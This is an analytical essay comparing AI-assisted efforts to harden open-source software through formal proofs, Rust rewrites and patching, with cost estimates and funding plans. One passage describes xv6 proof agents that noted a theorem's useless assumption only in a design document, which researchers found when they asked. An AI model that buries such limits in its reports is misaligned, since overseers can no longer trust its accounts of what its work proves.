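zlib is a C library that compresses and decompresses data inside countless other programs. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude convert it to Lean with very little human guidance, as de Moura describes in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*. Claude wrote a plain Lean version, ran it against the library's existing tests, and proved a theorem that amounts to this:

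```
for every compression level and all data under 1 GiB:
    decompress(compress(data)) = data
```

Claude chose the limit of 1 GiB (about a billion bytes) because it was enough to make the proof work. By June there was a better version of the theorem, which holds for any data within a maximum output size that the caller sets.

The theorem holds for any data up to the limit, but it does little for security. It covers only the matching compressor's output, whereas an attacker would send malformed data. It doesn't cover all valid files either, since other compressors can encode the same data differently. Even a pair of functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy it. So the evidence that the Lean program handles real zlib files comes mainly from the tests, as it would for a Rust translation.

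The proof also doesn't fix any flaws in the C library that browsers and operating systems use. To benefit, they would have to switch to the Lean version, lean-zip. De Moura says work is in progress on a faster version and a proof that it matches the first. Speed could well decide whether anyone switches. ImperialViolet's Zstandard decompressor was ten times slower than the standard tool, although it was a learning exercise.

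*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an outside test of lean-zip in April. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified, then had it attack the program over a weekend. In 106 million fuzzing runs, Claude found no memory errors in the Lean code. But it found a way to crash the archive reader, which had no proofs, and an out-of-bounds write in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on. A tiny file that declared an enormous size could trigger either fault.

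This is a very good result for the Lean code, but the theorem probably contributed little to it. Lean is a memory-safe language, and a Rust version might have done as well in the same test. The theorem adds the assurance that compression never corrupts a user's files, which matters a great deal for backups but less for keeping attackers out.

### WireGuard: the deployed C code, but no result yet

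WireGuard is virtual private network software included in the Linux kernel. Two computers start a connection with a handshake, in which they confirm each other's identity and agree on secret keys. Jason Donenfeld and Kevin Milner had already proved that the design of this handshake keeps the keys secret, according to WireGuard's *Formal Verification*. They used Tamarin, a tool that analyzes protocols and treats the encryption itself as unbreakable. Their proof covers only the design, so it doesn't rule out mistakes in the C code, such as one that lets an attacker overwrite memory.

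HighVoltage attempts to prove the code as well. RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived and funded it, and Galois' *High Voltage* sets out the plan. The project aims to prove that the roughly 1,200 lines of C that carry out the handshake in the deployed Linux kernel follow the protocol's specification and are memory-safe. Unlike the zlib project, it leaves the old C code in place, so a successful proof would protect existing users without requiring them to install anything. It would also suggest an alternative to rewriting the libraries on IFP's list.

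Two teams are working on the same code. Galois uses Rocq (formerly Coq), an older proof assistant with mature tools for reasoning about C. Math, Inc. uses Lean, whose equivalent tools are still under development. The experiment is sensibly designed because comparing the teams' results can help explain a failure. If only Galois succeeds, the likely obstacle is Lean's tools. If both teams get stuck at the same place, the problem is more likely to be the kernel code or the AI.

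Either proof would still depend on software outside the 1,200 lines. Galois's tools interpret C the way CompCert, a verified compiler, does, but Linux distributions build their kernels with GCC or Clang. A flaw elsewhere in the kernel could also corrupt the handshake, since kernel code shares the same memory.

Galois hoped to reduce the human work from person-years to days or weeks. seL4 needed more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. At that rate, WireGuard's handshake would need about 24,000 lines, a small proof by the standards of this year's AI projects. Yet in August 2026 Galois still described the proof as something the project "will attempt," and neither team appears to have published an outcome since, though they may still be working. The project is the best test so far of AI-written proofs on old kernel code. Galois called it a "win-win" because a failure would produce a detailed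 account of what went wrong, but that holds only if someone publishes the account.

### Signal: from Rust source to Lean

Signal's protocol encrypts messages in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. In April 2026 the Lean FRO and Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation launched Signal Shot, a joint effort with Signal to verify the protocol and its Rust implementation. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes the project as a challenge to the whole community. Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, plans to contribute.

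Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* explains how the code is translated into Lean. A tool called Charon reduces the Rust to a simpler form, and another called Aeneas turns that into Lean functions. Each Lean function returns a result, halts with an error or never finishes. People then write down what the function should do, and coding agents can write the proof that it does.

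*Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) includes an example from the arithmetic that Signal uses for its keys. The numbers are too large for a processor to handle at once, so the code splits each one into five 64-bit parts. It also takes shortcuts for speed, which makes errors hard to spot. Fuzzing could easily miss an error that appears for only a handful of the astronomical number of possible inputs. The theorem states that a function's output and input leave the same remainder when divided by a fixed prime, and that each of the five parts stays within a safe range.

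This route assumes that Aeneas translates the code correctly and that the Rust compiler builds the real program correctly. The proofs also rely on Rust's own rules for memory safety and don't cover unsafe Rust, which appears in parts of Signal's code. Some safe code can't be handled either, including calls to outside libraries and functions that work on many types of data. Runtime Verification works around this by rewriting the core of a function in simpler Rust and proving the rewrite. It considers the two versions equivalent, but the Lean proof covers only the rewrite, so it wouldn't catch a mistake made in the rewriting.

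Proofs still take substantial human work. Runtime Verification, which plans to take part in Signal Shot, says a first project, usually a single function or small module, takes two engineers four to eight weeks. When Signal Shot launched in April, it had working tools and finished proofs of some functions. Its contributors planned to verify the protocols and individual functions separately, then connect the two. Tegmark was asking volunteers to help with the specifications and the proofs.

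### Signal: proving the compiled program

In November 2026 Google DeepMind made that connection in a different way. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the compiled code of libsignal, Signal's own implementation of the protocol. They described in Lean what each instruction does on AArch64 processors, the type in nearly all phones. People guided one AI agent in writing the specifications, and a team of other agents searched for the proofs.

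The proofs cover how two people set up an encrypted conversation and how their keys change as they exchange messages. They show, among other things, that someone who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages, and that the conversation can become secure again after a theft. Working on compiled code also removes much of what Signal Shot has to trust. A mistake by the Rust compiler would show up in the compiled instructions, and unsafe Rust compiles to the same kinds of instructions as other Rust.

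The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, though *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives the figure as "over three million." The conclusions rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which people have to trust. A reviewer reading 500 lines a day could finish those in 52 working days, but would need 52 years to read the proofs. An independent audit is therefore feasible, though judging a specification takes more expertise than judging ordinary code.

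The project took four weeks, according to a WIRED report quoted in Schneier (2026), *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. This was surprisingly fast. In July, ImperialViolet had used several language models to try to prove that AArch64 code matched its Lean counterpart, working from an existing processor model, but got no further than tiny functions. Google DeepMind no doubt had far more computing power and expertise.

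The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they examined. When the researchers tried older versions of Signal with known flaws, AlphaProof Code identified the flaws and showed that the proofs couldn't succeed, which is evidence that the theorems weren't too weak to catch anything. This is a good check on the specification, and other projects could use it on any library with a record of past flaws. It can't reveal whether the specification fails to rule out a kind of flaw that Signal has never had.

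The proofs don't cover the app on people's phones. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the program was a small harness built around libsignal. It handles one-to-one messaging, so other parts of libsignal remain unproved. The library code was unmodified, but each new release or compiler version produces different instructions, and the agents would have to redo the proofs for them. Signal Shot's source-level proofs could still be useful, because Signal's developers can read them alongside the Rust they edit.

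### Other proofs close to deployment

Microsoft has used the path from Rust through Aeneas to Lean on SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports complete proofs for its Rust versions of two standard algorithms, ML-KEM and SHA3. Test versions of Windows already run this code. Like Google with giflib, Microsoft could adopt the code without having to persuade anyone else.

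*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, October 2026) reports that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, and the proofs average nearly 1.5 million lines per library. These proofs are weaker than proofs of full correctness, but they are probably the better trade-off for hardening because they apply to libraries that people already use and don't require maintainers to learn Rust or Lean.

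Experience with HACL\*, an older cryptographic library, suggests that errors are most likely to remain in code that the proofs don't cover. The library consists of 135,000 lines generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect it to different systems. Over nine years of use, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the connecting C, according to Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Both faults found in the outside test of lean-zip were also in code that the proofs didn't cover.

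### De Moura's verified stack

De Moura wants to go much further and rebuild the most important layers of modern software with proofs. The list starts with cryptography, because everything else relies on it, followed by basic libraries such as those for compression, storage engines such as SQLite, code that parses files and network messages, and finally compilers. People would first verify existing code and later write replacements from scratch in Lean. De Moura gives no budget or deadline and expects many teams to share the work.

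The targets overlap heavily with IFP's, and the replacements would face the same adoption problem, probably a worse one. A Lean library normally includes Lean's runtime, which makes it harder to use from C than a Rust library. De Moura says Lean is about as fast as Haskell and OCaml, which is too slow for many jobs that C libraries do. Developers can avoid both problems by converting the finished Lean program into another language. Amazon did this with SampCert, a verified tool that adds random noise to data to protect privacy. Its main routine runs more than twice as fast as a standard alternative, and an Amazon service already uses it.

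The proposal's strongest idea is that proofs combine. Two components can each pass their own tests and still fail together because their developers made different assumptions. If each is proved against a shared specification, they should work together. In lean-zip, however, the unproved archive reader passed an unchecked file size to the runtime and caused a crash. A stack would remain only partly verified for years, with many boundaries like this one.

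De Moura also argues that the company that supplies the AI shouldn't control the checker. AlphaProof Code meets this condition. Google DeepMind's agents wrote the proofs, and Lean's kernel, which a non-profit maintains, accepted them.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, the most ambitious public program in this area. The program began in 2024 with £59 million. Its original aim was to show that powerful AI could work in critical industries under mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build international agreement to deploy such AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper."

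Its director, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. AI had improved faster than ARIA expected, so the agency dropped its plan to train specialized models and moved the £18 million for that work into tools. It also concluded that early agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and decided to focus on making society more resilient. The program now aims to build an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write and check proofs. It will then try the tools on real systems, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier DARPA program in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter.

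The revised plan gives no new total budget. The tools are fully funded, but ARIA has yet to allocate some of the money for applications. Only part of the program would harden open-source code, because ARIA also wants to model power grids, medical devices and scientific questions.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since produced proofs on a scale that ARIA was still planning for in May, which strengthens the case for leaving proof search to the companies. ARIA is also funding ways for people to examine specifications and find their hidden assumptions. This looks like the better use of public money, because 26,000 trusted lines are still a lot for anyone outside Google to audit. The program is due to end in late 2027.

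## What it would take to prove larger programs correct

The proofs about zlib, Signal and the 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries cover either small amounts of code or only selected security properties. Whether anyone could prove a whole library like SQLite correct depends on how quickly the cost rises with size. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the blog A Strange Attractor, estimates this with a formula:

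effort = *P* × (*n*/*L*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *n* is the number of lines to prove, and *P* is the effort that a reference project of *L* lines took. The reference is the seL4 kernel, with *L* = 10,000 lines and *P* = 20 person-years. A program of 100,000 lines is ten times as long, so it would take 100 times the effort, or 2,000 person-years. If AI made the work ten times faster, it would take 200 person-years, or five years for a team of 40.

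The essay suggests five widely used programs as candidates. The formula gives these costs:

| Program | Lines | Person-years without AI | With a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker (runs virtual machines at Amazon) | 50,000 | 500 | 50 |
| zlib | 55,000 | 605 | 61 |
| libcurl | 149,000 | 4,440 | 444 |
| KVM (runs virtual machines in Linux) | 150,000 | 4,500 | 450 |
| SQLite | 156,000 | 4,867 | 487 |

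Errors in the line count can change the estimate a lot. zlib's repository includes sample programs and contributed extras that nobody needs to prove correct. If these made up half of the 55,000 lines, the estimated effort without AI would drop from 605 person-years to about 150.

Because the effort grows with the square of a program's length, a tenfold speed-up in proving lets the same team prove a program only about 3.2 times as long. For the Linux kernel's 40 million lines, the formula gives 320 million person-years, or nearly two years of work by the entire US workforce. The essay therefore advises funders to choose programs under 200,000 lines unless they want to bet on a dramatic advance in AI.

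### Where the square comes from

The formula combines three findings. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of research on verified software, reports that effort grows in proportion to the length of a proof, and that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the property being proved. The third finding is that the specification grows roughly in proportion to the code, at least for parts of seL4. So doubling the code roughly doubles the specification and quadruples the proof and the work.

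One likely reason is that every function in a kernel has to preserve every rule about the kernel's data. With 50 functions and 50 rules there are 2,500 combinations to check, and with 100 of each there are 10,000.

The second finding is the weakest part of the argument. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), it comes from a study of the statements inside seL4's proofs and other large collections. The formula applies the result to whole programs, as if each were one long statement. If effort instead rose in proportion to size, proving 100,000 lines correct would take 200 person-years without help from AI.

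Estimates of the effort behind seL4 also differ. Ebner (2026), in *SafeJIT*, attributes only about 11 of the 20 person-years to the proof itself and the rest to tools and frameworks. The seL4 team thought a repeat would take eight. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives 12 person-years for 8,500 lines, while Ammann gives 27 for 9,300. By these estimates, 100,000 lines would take anywhere from 800 to 3,100 person-years.

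The essay doesn't check its formula against a second data point, the verified compiler CompCert, which took six person-years. It counts CompCert as 46,000 lines, for which the formula would give 423 person-years, about 70 times too many. But that count probably includes the proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* puts the compiler itself at about 6,000 lines, for which the formula gives seven person-years, close to the actual six. Simple proportion would give 12, only twice the actual figure, so CompCert isn't enough to settle whether effort grows with the square of the number of lines.

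### Splitting a program into parts

Suppose the 100,000-line program consists of ten parts of 10,000 lines, and a team can prove each part without looking inside the others. Each part takes 20 person-years to prove, for a total of 200. The split saves as much work as a tenfold AI speed-up would. With 100 parts, the total falls to 20 person-years, plus the work of specifying how the parts interact.

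That extra work can be large, because each part needs a precise interface and something has to stop the parts from interfering with each other. In C, a stray write in one part can corrupt any other. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* describes LionsOS, an operating system that addresses this by using many small components and relying on seL4 to enforce the boundaries between them. An old library may have no such boundaries, and adding them could mean rewriting much of it. Proofs from different tools may not fit together either. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* says there are dozens of incompatible formal models of C.

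Separation logic makes it possible to divide the proof without changing the code. Each function's part of the proof specifies which memory the function may use and relies only on the specifications of the functions it calls, so several agents can work on different functions at once. Two projects used this method this fall, and they provide the best evidence so far of what AI-written proofs cost.

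### What two AI-written proofs cost

The essay's most plausible estimate was a speed-up of three to ten times over the next few years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, two MIT researchers, have probably already beaten that. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), they used Claude agents to verify xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. They proved that the compiled kernel always maintains its internal rules, and that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors.

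For a program of this size, the formula gives 8.9 person-years. Two people working every day for 102 days is 0.56 person-years, so the speed-up was about sixteenfold. It drops to about sixfold if we use the eight person-years that seL4's team thought a repeat would take. But the 20 person-year figure is fairer, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had to build their framework from scratch. Their kernel runs on several processor cores at once, which the verified version of seL4 doesn't. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000.

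In four weeks, Ebner, working alone at Microsoft, used agents to write a small JavaScript engine of about 6,500 lines of C and prove that no input can crash it. The proof covers the machine code that the engine generates while it runs, a frequent source of browser exploits. By the same arithmetic, the speed-up was even larger, at more than a hundredfold, but this isn't a like-for-like comparison. Ebner proved that the engine is safe, but not that it computes the right answers, and could reuse parts of the xv6 framework. The agents had also designed the engine to be easy to verify, an advantage that old libraries don't have.

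Other results this year are more modest. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), an agent drafted a small piece of theory for $70 and a day of human review, compared with about five days of human work. In February, Zhang et al. reported in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) that their system could prove a little over half of the theorems in its tests. Such a system is useful for filling in an existing proof, but it leaves the design to people.

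Both large projects verified programs smaller than seL4, so they show that AI reduces the effort a proof takes, but not how that effort grows with program size. If the sixteenfold speed-up holds and effort still grows with the square of program size, verifying zlib would take about 38 person-years and SQLite about 300. Someone would have to verify a program of at least 50,000 lines to find out whether effort still grows at that rate.

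### What the agents couldn't do alone

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents poor at choosing abstractions. When the agents verified the file system, they described everything in terms of the bytes on the disk, so their specifications became enormous and broke easily. Once the researchers made them introduce files and directories as concepts, the agents could finish the proofs. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to the goal, and the researchers had to discard the work and start again with a clearer plan. Such problems might make larger programs more expensive to verify even when the proofs cost almost nothing.

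Ebner wrote only about 180 prompts, 68 of which were versions of "Excellent work, please continue!" But on the fifth day Ebner noticed that the agents weren't using separation logic, which a less experienced supervisor might have missed. They then had to convert 28,000 lines of proof to it.

Supervisors also have to check what a theorem assumes. The xv6 agents had finished a proof that files survive a power failure, but the theorem, though true, was useless because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether any work remained.

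AI makes it much easier to keep proofs up to date. Re-verifying seL4 after adding one feature took about a person-year, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved their proofs to a new version of xv6 26 times, and the typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. Most of the xv6 changes were much smaller than a new kernel feature, but 35 minutes is short enough for proofs to keep up with a library that changes every week.

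### Who knows what the software should do

Even when proofs are easy to produce, they are useful only if someone can say what to prove. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes defects that proofs missed in security software written and verified by AI agents. One encoder passed every proof but worked for only one of its possible settings. Ordinary tests, connections to other software and human review of the specifications revealed mistakes like this.

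*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an August 2026 essay for philanthropists, calls it "foolish" to pay a few San Francisco startups to mass-produce verified replacements for open-source software. Many requirements for old software exist only in emails, bug reports and developers' memories, so an AI wouldn't know to put them in a specification. A funder who accepts this should keep the old code where possible, and pay people to find out what its users depend on before anyone replaces it.

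Adam Chlipala, a researcher in formal verification, replied in the comments that recovering old requirements won't matter much in the long term. Chlipala's example is the control software for one process in a nuclear power plant. Even if nobody remembers why the software works as it does, AI could redesign the entire plant around the simpler goal of producing electricity safely. Chlipala's *Rewrite All the Code, All the Time* proposes keeping the formal specification as the lasting product and regenerating the code whenever requirements change. The specification would have to be strict enough that the customer would be satisfied with any program that met it, even one written by a hostile contractor, and English is too ambiguous for that.

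The xv6 project partly supports Chlipala's argument. The researchers didn't have to trust the specifications of individual functions, because any error that mattered would have made the final proof fail. But the final theorem needs about 1,600 lines to state what the console may show for a handful of commands, so a specification for a whole power plant would hardly be simple. Chlipala also expects the tools to take a few years. Funding this approach might produce better software later, but it would do little for the libraries that attackers can search in 2027.

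Another commenter thinks specification is easy if people choose the right boundary. Specifying all of Linux is very hard, but it is easy to say that no program in a sandbox can write to a file outside it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved something close to this for xv6. Their sandbox can run any program, and that program can change the file system only through files that were already open when it started. The exception shows that even a simple rule needs careful wording. The rule also doesn't stop the program from printing a fake command prompt.

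Boundary rules look like the best investment for hardening existing code soon. Memory safety, for example, means the same thing for every C library, so nobody has to search old emails to specify it. A funder could start with sandboxes, virtual machines and code that reads untrusted files. These rules won't catch everything. A rule that a logging library must never load code from the network would have prevented the Log4j vulnerability, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

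### Plans for funding proof work

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* wants more experts around the world and better tools for them, so that each can secure more systems. It proposes:

- an international fellowship, a school for researchers and an online bootcamp of two to three months for software engineers
- small teams of experts who would work inside companies and cities to harden their systems
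- libraries of specifications that many programs could reuse
- competitions in hardening software, with a public leaderboard to attract AI companies
- bounties for errors in proof tools

The essay gives no budget and warns that finding someone to lead the program would be hard. Reusable specifications look especially worthwhile, since one good description of a file format could serve every library that reads it. The case for a short bootcamp is weaker. A bootcamp could teach engineers to run the tools and spot an empty theorem, but researchers with much more experience made the decisions that rescued the xv6 and JavaScript proofs. Chlipala thinks university research groups already train such people better than AI safety fellowships do, although Chlipala runs one of these groups and invited funders to get in touch.

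In May, the Safeguarded AI program at the UK's ARIA opened a £20 million funding call for three to six teams to build security-critical components and prove their main security properties. Each team gets about £2.5–3.5 million and works in eight-week cycles. The team builds and proves for six weeks, an independent team attacks the result for a week, and the last week is for choosing the next target.

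Six teams of three people working for 15 months would supply 22.5 person-years. By the formula, a tenfold speed-up would let each team fully verify one program of about 13,700 lines, for a total of about 82,000. If all six teams worked on a single program, they could verify only about 34,000 lines. Proving selected security properties should take less work than full verification, but the calculation supports ARIA's choice of several small components. ARIA now reviews applications every quarter, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives November 30 as the date for notifying the latest applicants.

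Private investors are spending more. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* reports on a company that well-known verification researchers Clark Barrett and Ilya Sergey helped found this year. Its $70m seed round was well over twice the size of ARIA's call. But a company has to earn a return, so neglected libraries may still need public money.

### Errors in the proof tools

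As people prove more code correct, they rely more on the tools that check the proofs. The loopholes Tao warned about, called soundness bugs, make a tool accept a false statement as proved. An attacker could use one to pass off a malicious change as verified.

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* reports that a recent AI model found confirmed soundness bugs in four of five popular tools (z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus) and none in the fifth, ACL2. The test was informal, and the essay doesn't say how easily a real project could run into the bugs. But one person found them with one model, so bounties would be a cheap way to find more. The essay also proposes giving soundness bugs CVE numbers, so that people who rely on a proof would hear about them as they do about other flaws. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, names proof checkers as a possible target for ARIA's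 teams.

Checking a result in two systems gives some protection. After finishing the xv6 proof in Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent move it to Lean. The agent found that the software translating the official RISC-V processor description into Lean handled "and" and "or" incorrectly. Ebner found that the same translator had omitted a pair of parentheses, which made every floating-point register eight bits wide. Even a perfect proof checker would have missed both mistakes, because they were in the description of the machine that the theorem was about.

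People can make such mistakes too, or let an AI make them. Ebner's agents first assumed that a processor would always see newly generated code immediately, which isn't true of real RISC-V chips. An agent based on a different AI model spotted the error within minutes when Ebner asked it to challenge the safety claim. With the assumption corrected, the proof failed, which revealed a real bug in the engine.

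Kaashoek and Zeldovich also compared their model of the computer with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip. Their 77 tests revealed 35 differences. Many were harmless, but in one case the model's disk always carried out requests in order, while the emulator's disk sometimes didn't. The researchers had to correct the model and repair the disk driver's proof. Bounties for errors in Lean or Rocq wouldn't cover this kind of mistake, so a funder should also offer bounties for errors in hardware models.

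## Targets, costs and deadlines compared

The largest plans for hardening open-source code have delivered the least so far. The table compares them with projects that have finished some of their work. One row, the $1.9 billion for patching open-source software, is only an estimate from niplav's blog post *Patching All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software* (2025).

| Case | Target | Route | Amount of code | Cost | Deadline or finish | Delivered by December 2026 |
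|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Refactor | Important C and C++ libraries with few maintainers | Rewrite in Rust | 100 million lines | $98 million | Before 2030 | Grants to explore founding a non-profit |
| Operation Patchlight | Heavily used open-source projects; tools for infrastructure defenders | Find-and-patch | No figure | $2.4 billion | End of 2027 | Not funded as proposed |
| niplav's estimate | All security-relevant open-source code | Find-and-patch | A guessed range | $1.9 billion ($31 million to $168 billion) | Possibly under a year | Nothing; an estimate only |
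| AI Cyber Challenge final | Copies of 28 open-source repositories | Find-and-patch | 9.6 million lines in the 24 scored projects | $359,000 to run | August 2025 | 43 planted flaws patched |
| Project Glasswing, open-source part | Projects that Anthropic scans | Find-and-patch | Reports to 680 projects | Part of $100 million in AI credits | None | 629 flaws patched |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime | GitHub's own product | Rewrite in Rust | 800,000 lines | $120,000 for AI | 14.5 weeks | In use |
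| Ubuntu's core utilities | About 100 basic commands | Rewrite in Rust, mostly by people | No figure | Not published | October 2026 | All in use by default |
| Verified stack | Cryptography, core libraries, storage, parsers, compilers | Proof, later rewrites in Lean | No figure | No budget | None | A Lean version of zlib with one main theorem |
| Proof-cost essay | Firecracker, libcurl, SQLite, KVM, zlib | Proof of existing code | 560,000 lines | About 1,500 person-years with a tenfold AI speed-up | "Next few years" | No full proof of any of the five |

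GitHub and Canonical controlled what their own users got, but the plans for shared libraries need other people's consent. Even the US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse coordinates fixes without ordering companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

### Which code each plan would choose

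The target lists overlap most on code that reads untrusted data. IFP would start with parsers, network protocols and system utilities. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura also lists parsers and protocols, because every message passes through them. zlib and libcurl, two of the five candidates in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, would fit on both lists.

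The other three candidates are harder to place. SQLite is also on de Moura's list, but IFP doesn't mention storage engines. Firecracker is already written in Rust, so the Great Refactor would have nothing to translate. KVM is part of the Linux kernel, and users can't replace it the way they can replace a library.

Some of these differences follow from what each route can fix. De Moura puts cryptography first, and proofs suit it well. A program's running time can reveal parts of a secret key, even if the program is memory-safe and passes every test. Rust doesn't prevent this, but a proof can rule it out if the specification covers timing. A verified SQLite could also guarantee that a power failure during a write never corrupts the database. Compilers appear only on de Moura's list. Attackers can seldom send input to a compiler, so a patching campaign has little reason to start there. But a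 compiler bug can make a program behave differently from what was proved about its source code.

Proof effort may grow with the square of a program's length, whereas translation costs rise roughly in proportion to length. IFP can therefore aim to translate a very large total amount of code.

Patching depends on maintainers accepting the patches. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) lists curl, Python, Go, aiohttp, Sigstore and NATS Server among its first participants, and all have maintainers who agreed to take part. Several are written mainly in memory-safe languages, so IFP would have little reason to pick them.

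A neglected library with poor tests fits none of these lists well, although it is the kind of code that worries IFP most. A translator has no good tests to check the new version against, there may be nobody to review a patch, and nobody remembers the code well enough to write a full specification. Proving basic memory safety requires the least from such a library because the rule is the same for every program. But if the proof fails because of a real flaw, someone still has to fix the flaw.

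### libcurl on every list

libcurl has 149,000 lines, and billions of devices contain it. By IFP's criteria it is nearly ideal: an important network library with thousands of test cases. It fails only on neglect, since it has an active team and a well-known lead developer. That one failure matters a lot. Two AI-made Rust versions of curl already exist, and IFP's non-profit would add little by making a third.

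De Moura would include libcurl as an implementation of HTTP. But libcurl leaves encryption to a separate library, so a proof about libcurl alone would have to assume that the encryption works. This is a good reason to begin with cryptography. A new version written in Lean would also have to offer the same functions as the old one. The proof-cost essay gives the example of miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that secures web connections. It took ten years to develop, but few programs use it, partly because they would need rewriting to call its functions.

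The essay recommends programs under 200,000 lines, and libcurl qualifies. By the essay's formula, verifying libcurl would take 444 person-years with a tenfold AI speed-up. At the $220,000 salary that IFP budgets for a verification expert, plus 40% for benefits and taxes, that would cost about $137 million, more than the budget for the whole Great Refactor. libcurl supports many protocols besides HTTP, so a team could start with part of it. Proving a third of the code would take a ninth of the effort, if the rest can be kept separate.

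Brundage wants Patchlight to pay for "load-bearing" projects, especially those that critical infrastructure relies on, and libcurl clearly qualifies. A search would cost only about $800 at the average price in DARPA's final. But curl's developers already receive more reports than they can comfortably handle, so paying someone to review them would help more than another search.

libcurl therefore meets most of the criteria on every list and would still be a poor choice for much of the money. None of the criteria takes account of work that other people are already doing. A funder could correct this by asking the maintainers what they lack before choosing a route.

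### What a line costs

Dividing each cost by the number of lines gives prices that differ by a factor of more than 100,000:

| Case | Cost per line | What the figure includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, average system | $0.005 | Cloud computing and AI for searching and patching | Developing the system, test harnesses, human review |
| Great Refactor, AI only | $0.05 | AI services | All staff |
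| GitHub's runtime | $0.15 | AI charges | All staff |
| Bun | $0.31 | AI at list prices | All staff |
| Great Refactor, total | $0.98 | Staff, AI, grants, outside testing, overheads | Maintenance after five years |
| xv6 kernel proof | About $26 | Two researchers' time at IFP's rates, AI subscriptions | Later updates |
| seL4 kernel proof | About $600 | 20 person-years at IFP's rates, including new tools | Later updates |

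The lowest figure is based on Carney's total cost of $359,000. Dividing that by the 9.6 million distinct lines in the scored projects gives 3.7 cents per line, but this covers seven systems searching the same code. The average for one system is about half a cent per line.

The cost per line of a rewrite also depends on whether old or new lines are counted. Bun's AI bill was 31 cents per line of the old Zig code. *Agent-Driven Codebase Rewrites* (Vaughan, 2026) counts 1,009,257 lines of Rust in the merged change, which would make it 16 cents per new line. Counting new lines makes a model that writes longer code look cheaper. The change also contained 13,365 unsafe blocks, whose lines are counted the same as any others.

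GitHub's figure excludes staff costs, but adding them may not raise it much. Stephen Toub's three weeks of work would add about two cents a line at IFP's rate for a Rust engineer. Nobody has published how long his colleagues spent on reviews and on connecting the new runtime to other programs.

These prices buy different things. For half a cent, DARPA got one search by a 2025 system, and any flaws it missed stayed in the code. GitHub's old code was already memory-safe, so its 15 cents mostly bought speed. Jovanović reports that the new runtime was three to six times faster when run as a separate process. IFP's 98 cents would remove most memory-safety flaws from a line, including undiscovered ones, if the translation is correct and people adopt it. The $600 for seL4 bought a proof that the code does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger guarantee.

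A price per line is also misleading for proofs because it rises with the size of the program. The proof-cost essay sets the limit for a major project at 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work that had gone into Linux. At IFP's rates, that much work would cost $2.3 billion, nearly all of Patchlight's budget. With the xv6 project's sixteenfold speed-up, the same money would pay for proofs of 60 programs of 100,000 lines each (six million lines in total), or of a single program of only about 775,000 lines.

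Patching and rewriting are more fairly compared by the cost of removing one flaw. The top three teams in DARPA's final spent $1,600 to $3,300 per correct patch. At 98 cents a line, rewriting costs the same per flaw if the code has one memory-safety flaw in every 1,600 to 3,400 lines, and it is cheaper only if flaws are more common than that. IFP's savings estimate implies about one per 1,350 lines, which slightly favors rewriting. With one per 10,000 lines, patching would be three to six times cheaper. This calculation leaves out the time maintainers spend on patches and any new bugs from translation, and it assumes that a search can find the flaws.

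### The deadlines and the pace of attack

niplav's deadline is the shortest and has the clearest reasoning behind it. Once AI can find flaws automatically, defenders have until open-weight models catch up, which the post puts at potentially less than a year. It expected attackers to use models six to nine months behind the best. AISI now puts the gap for open-weight models at four to six months.

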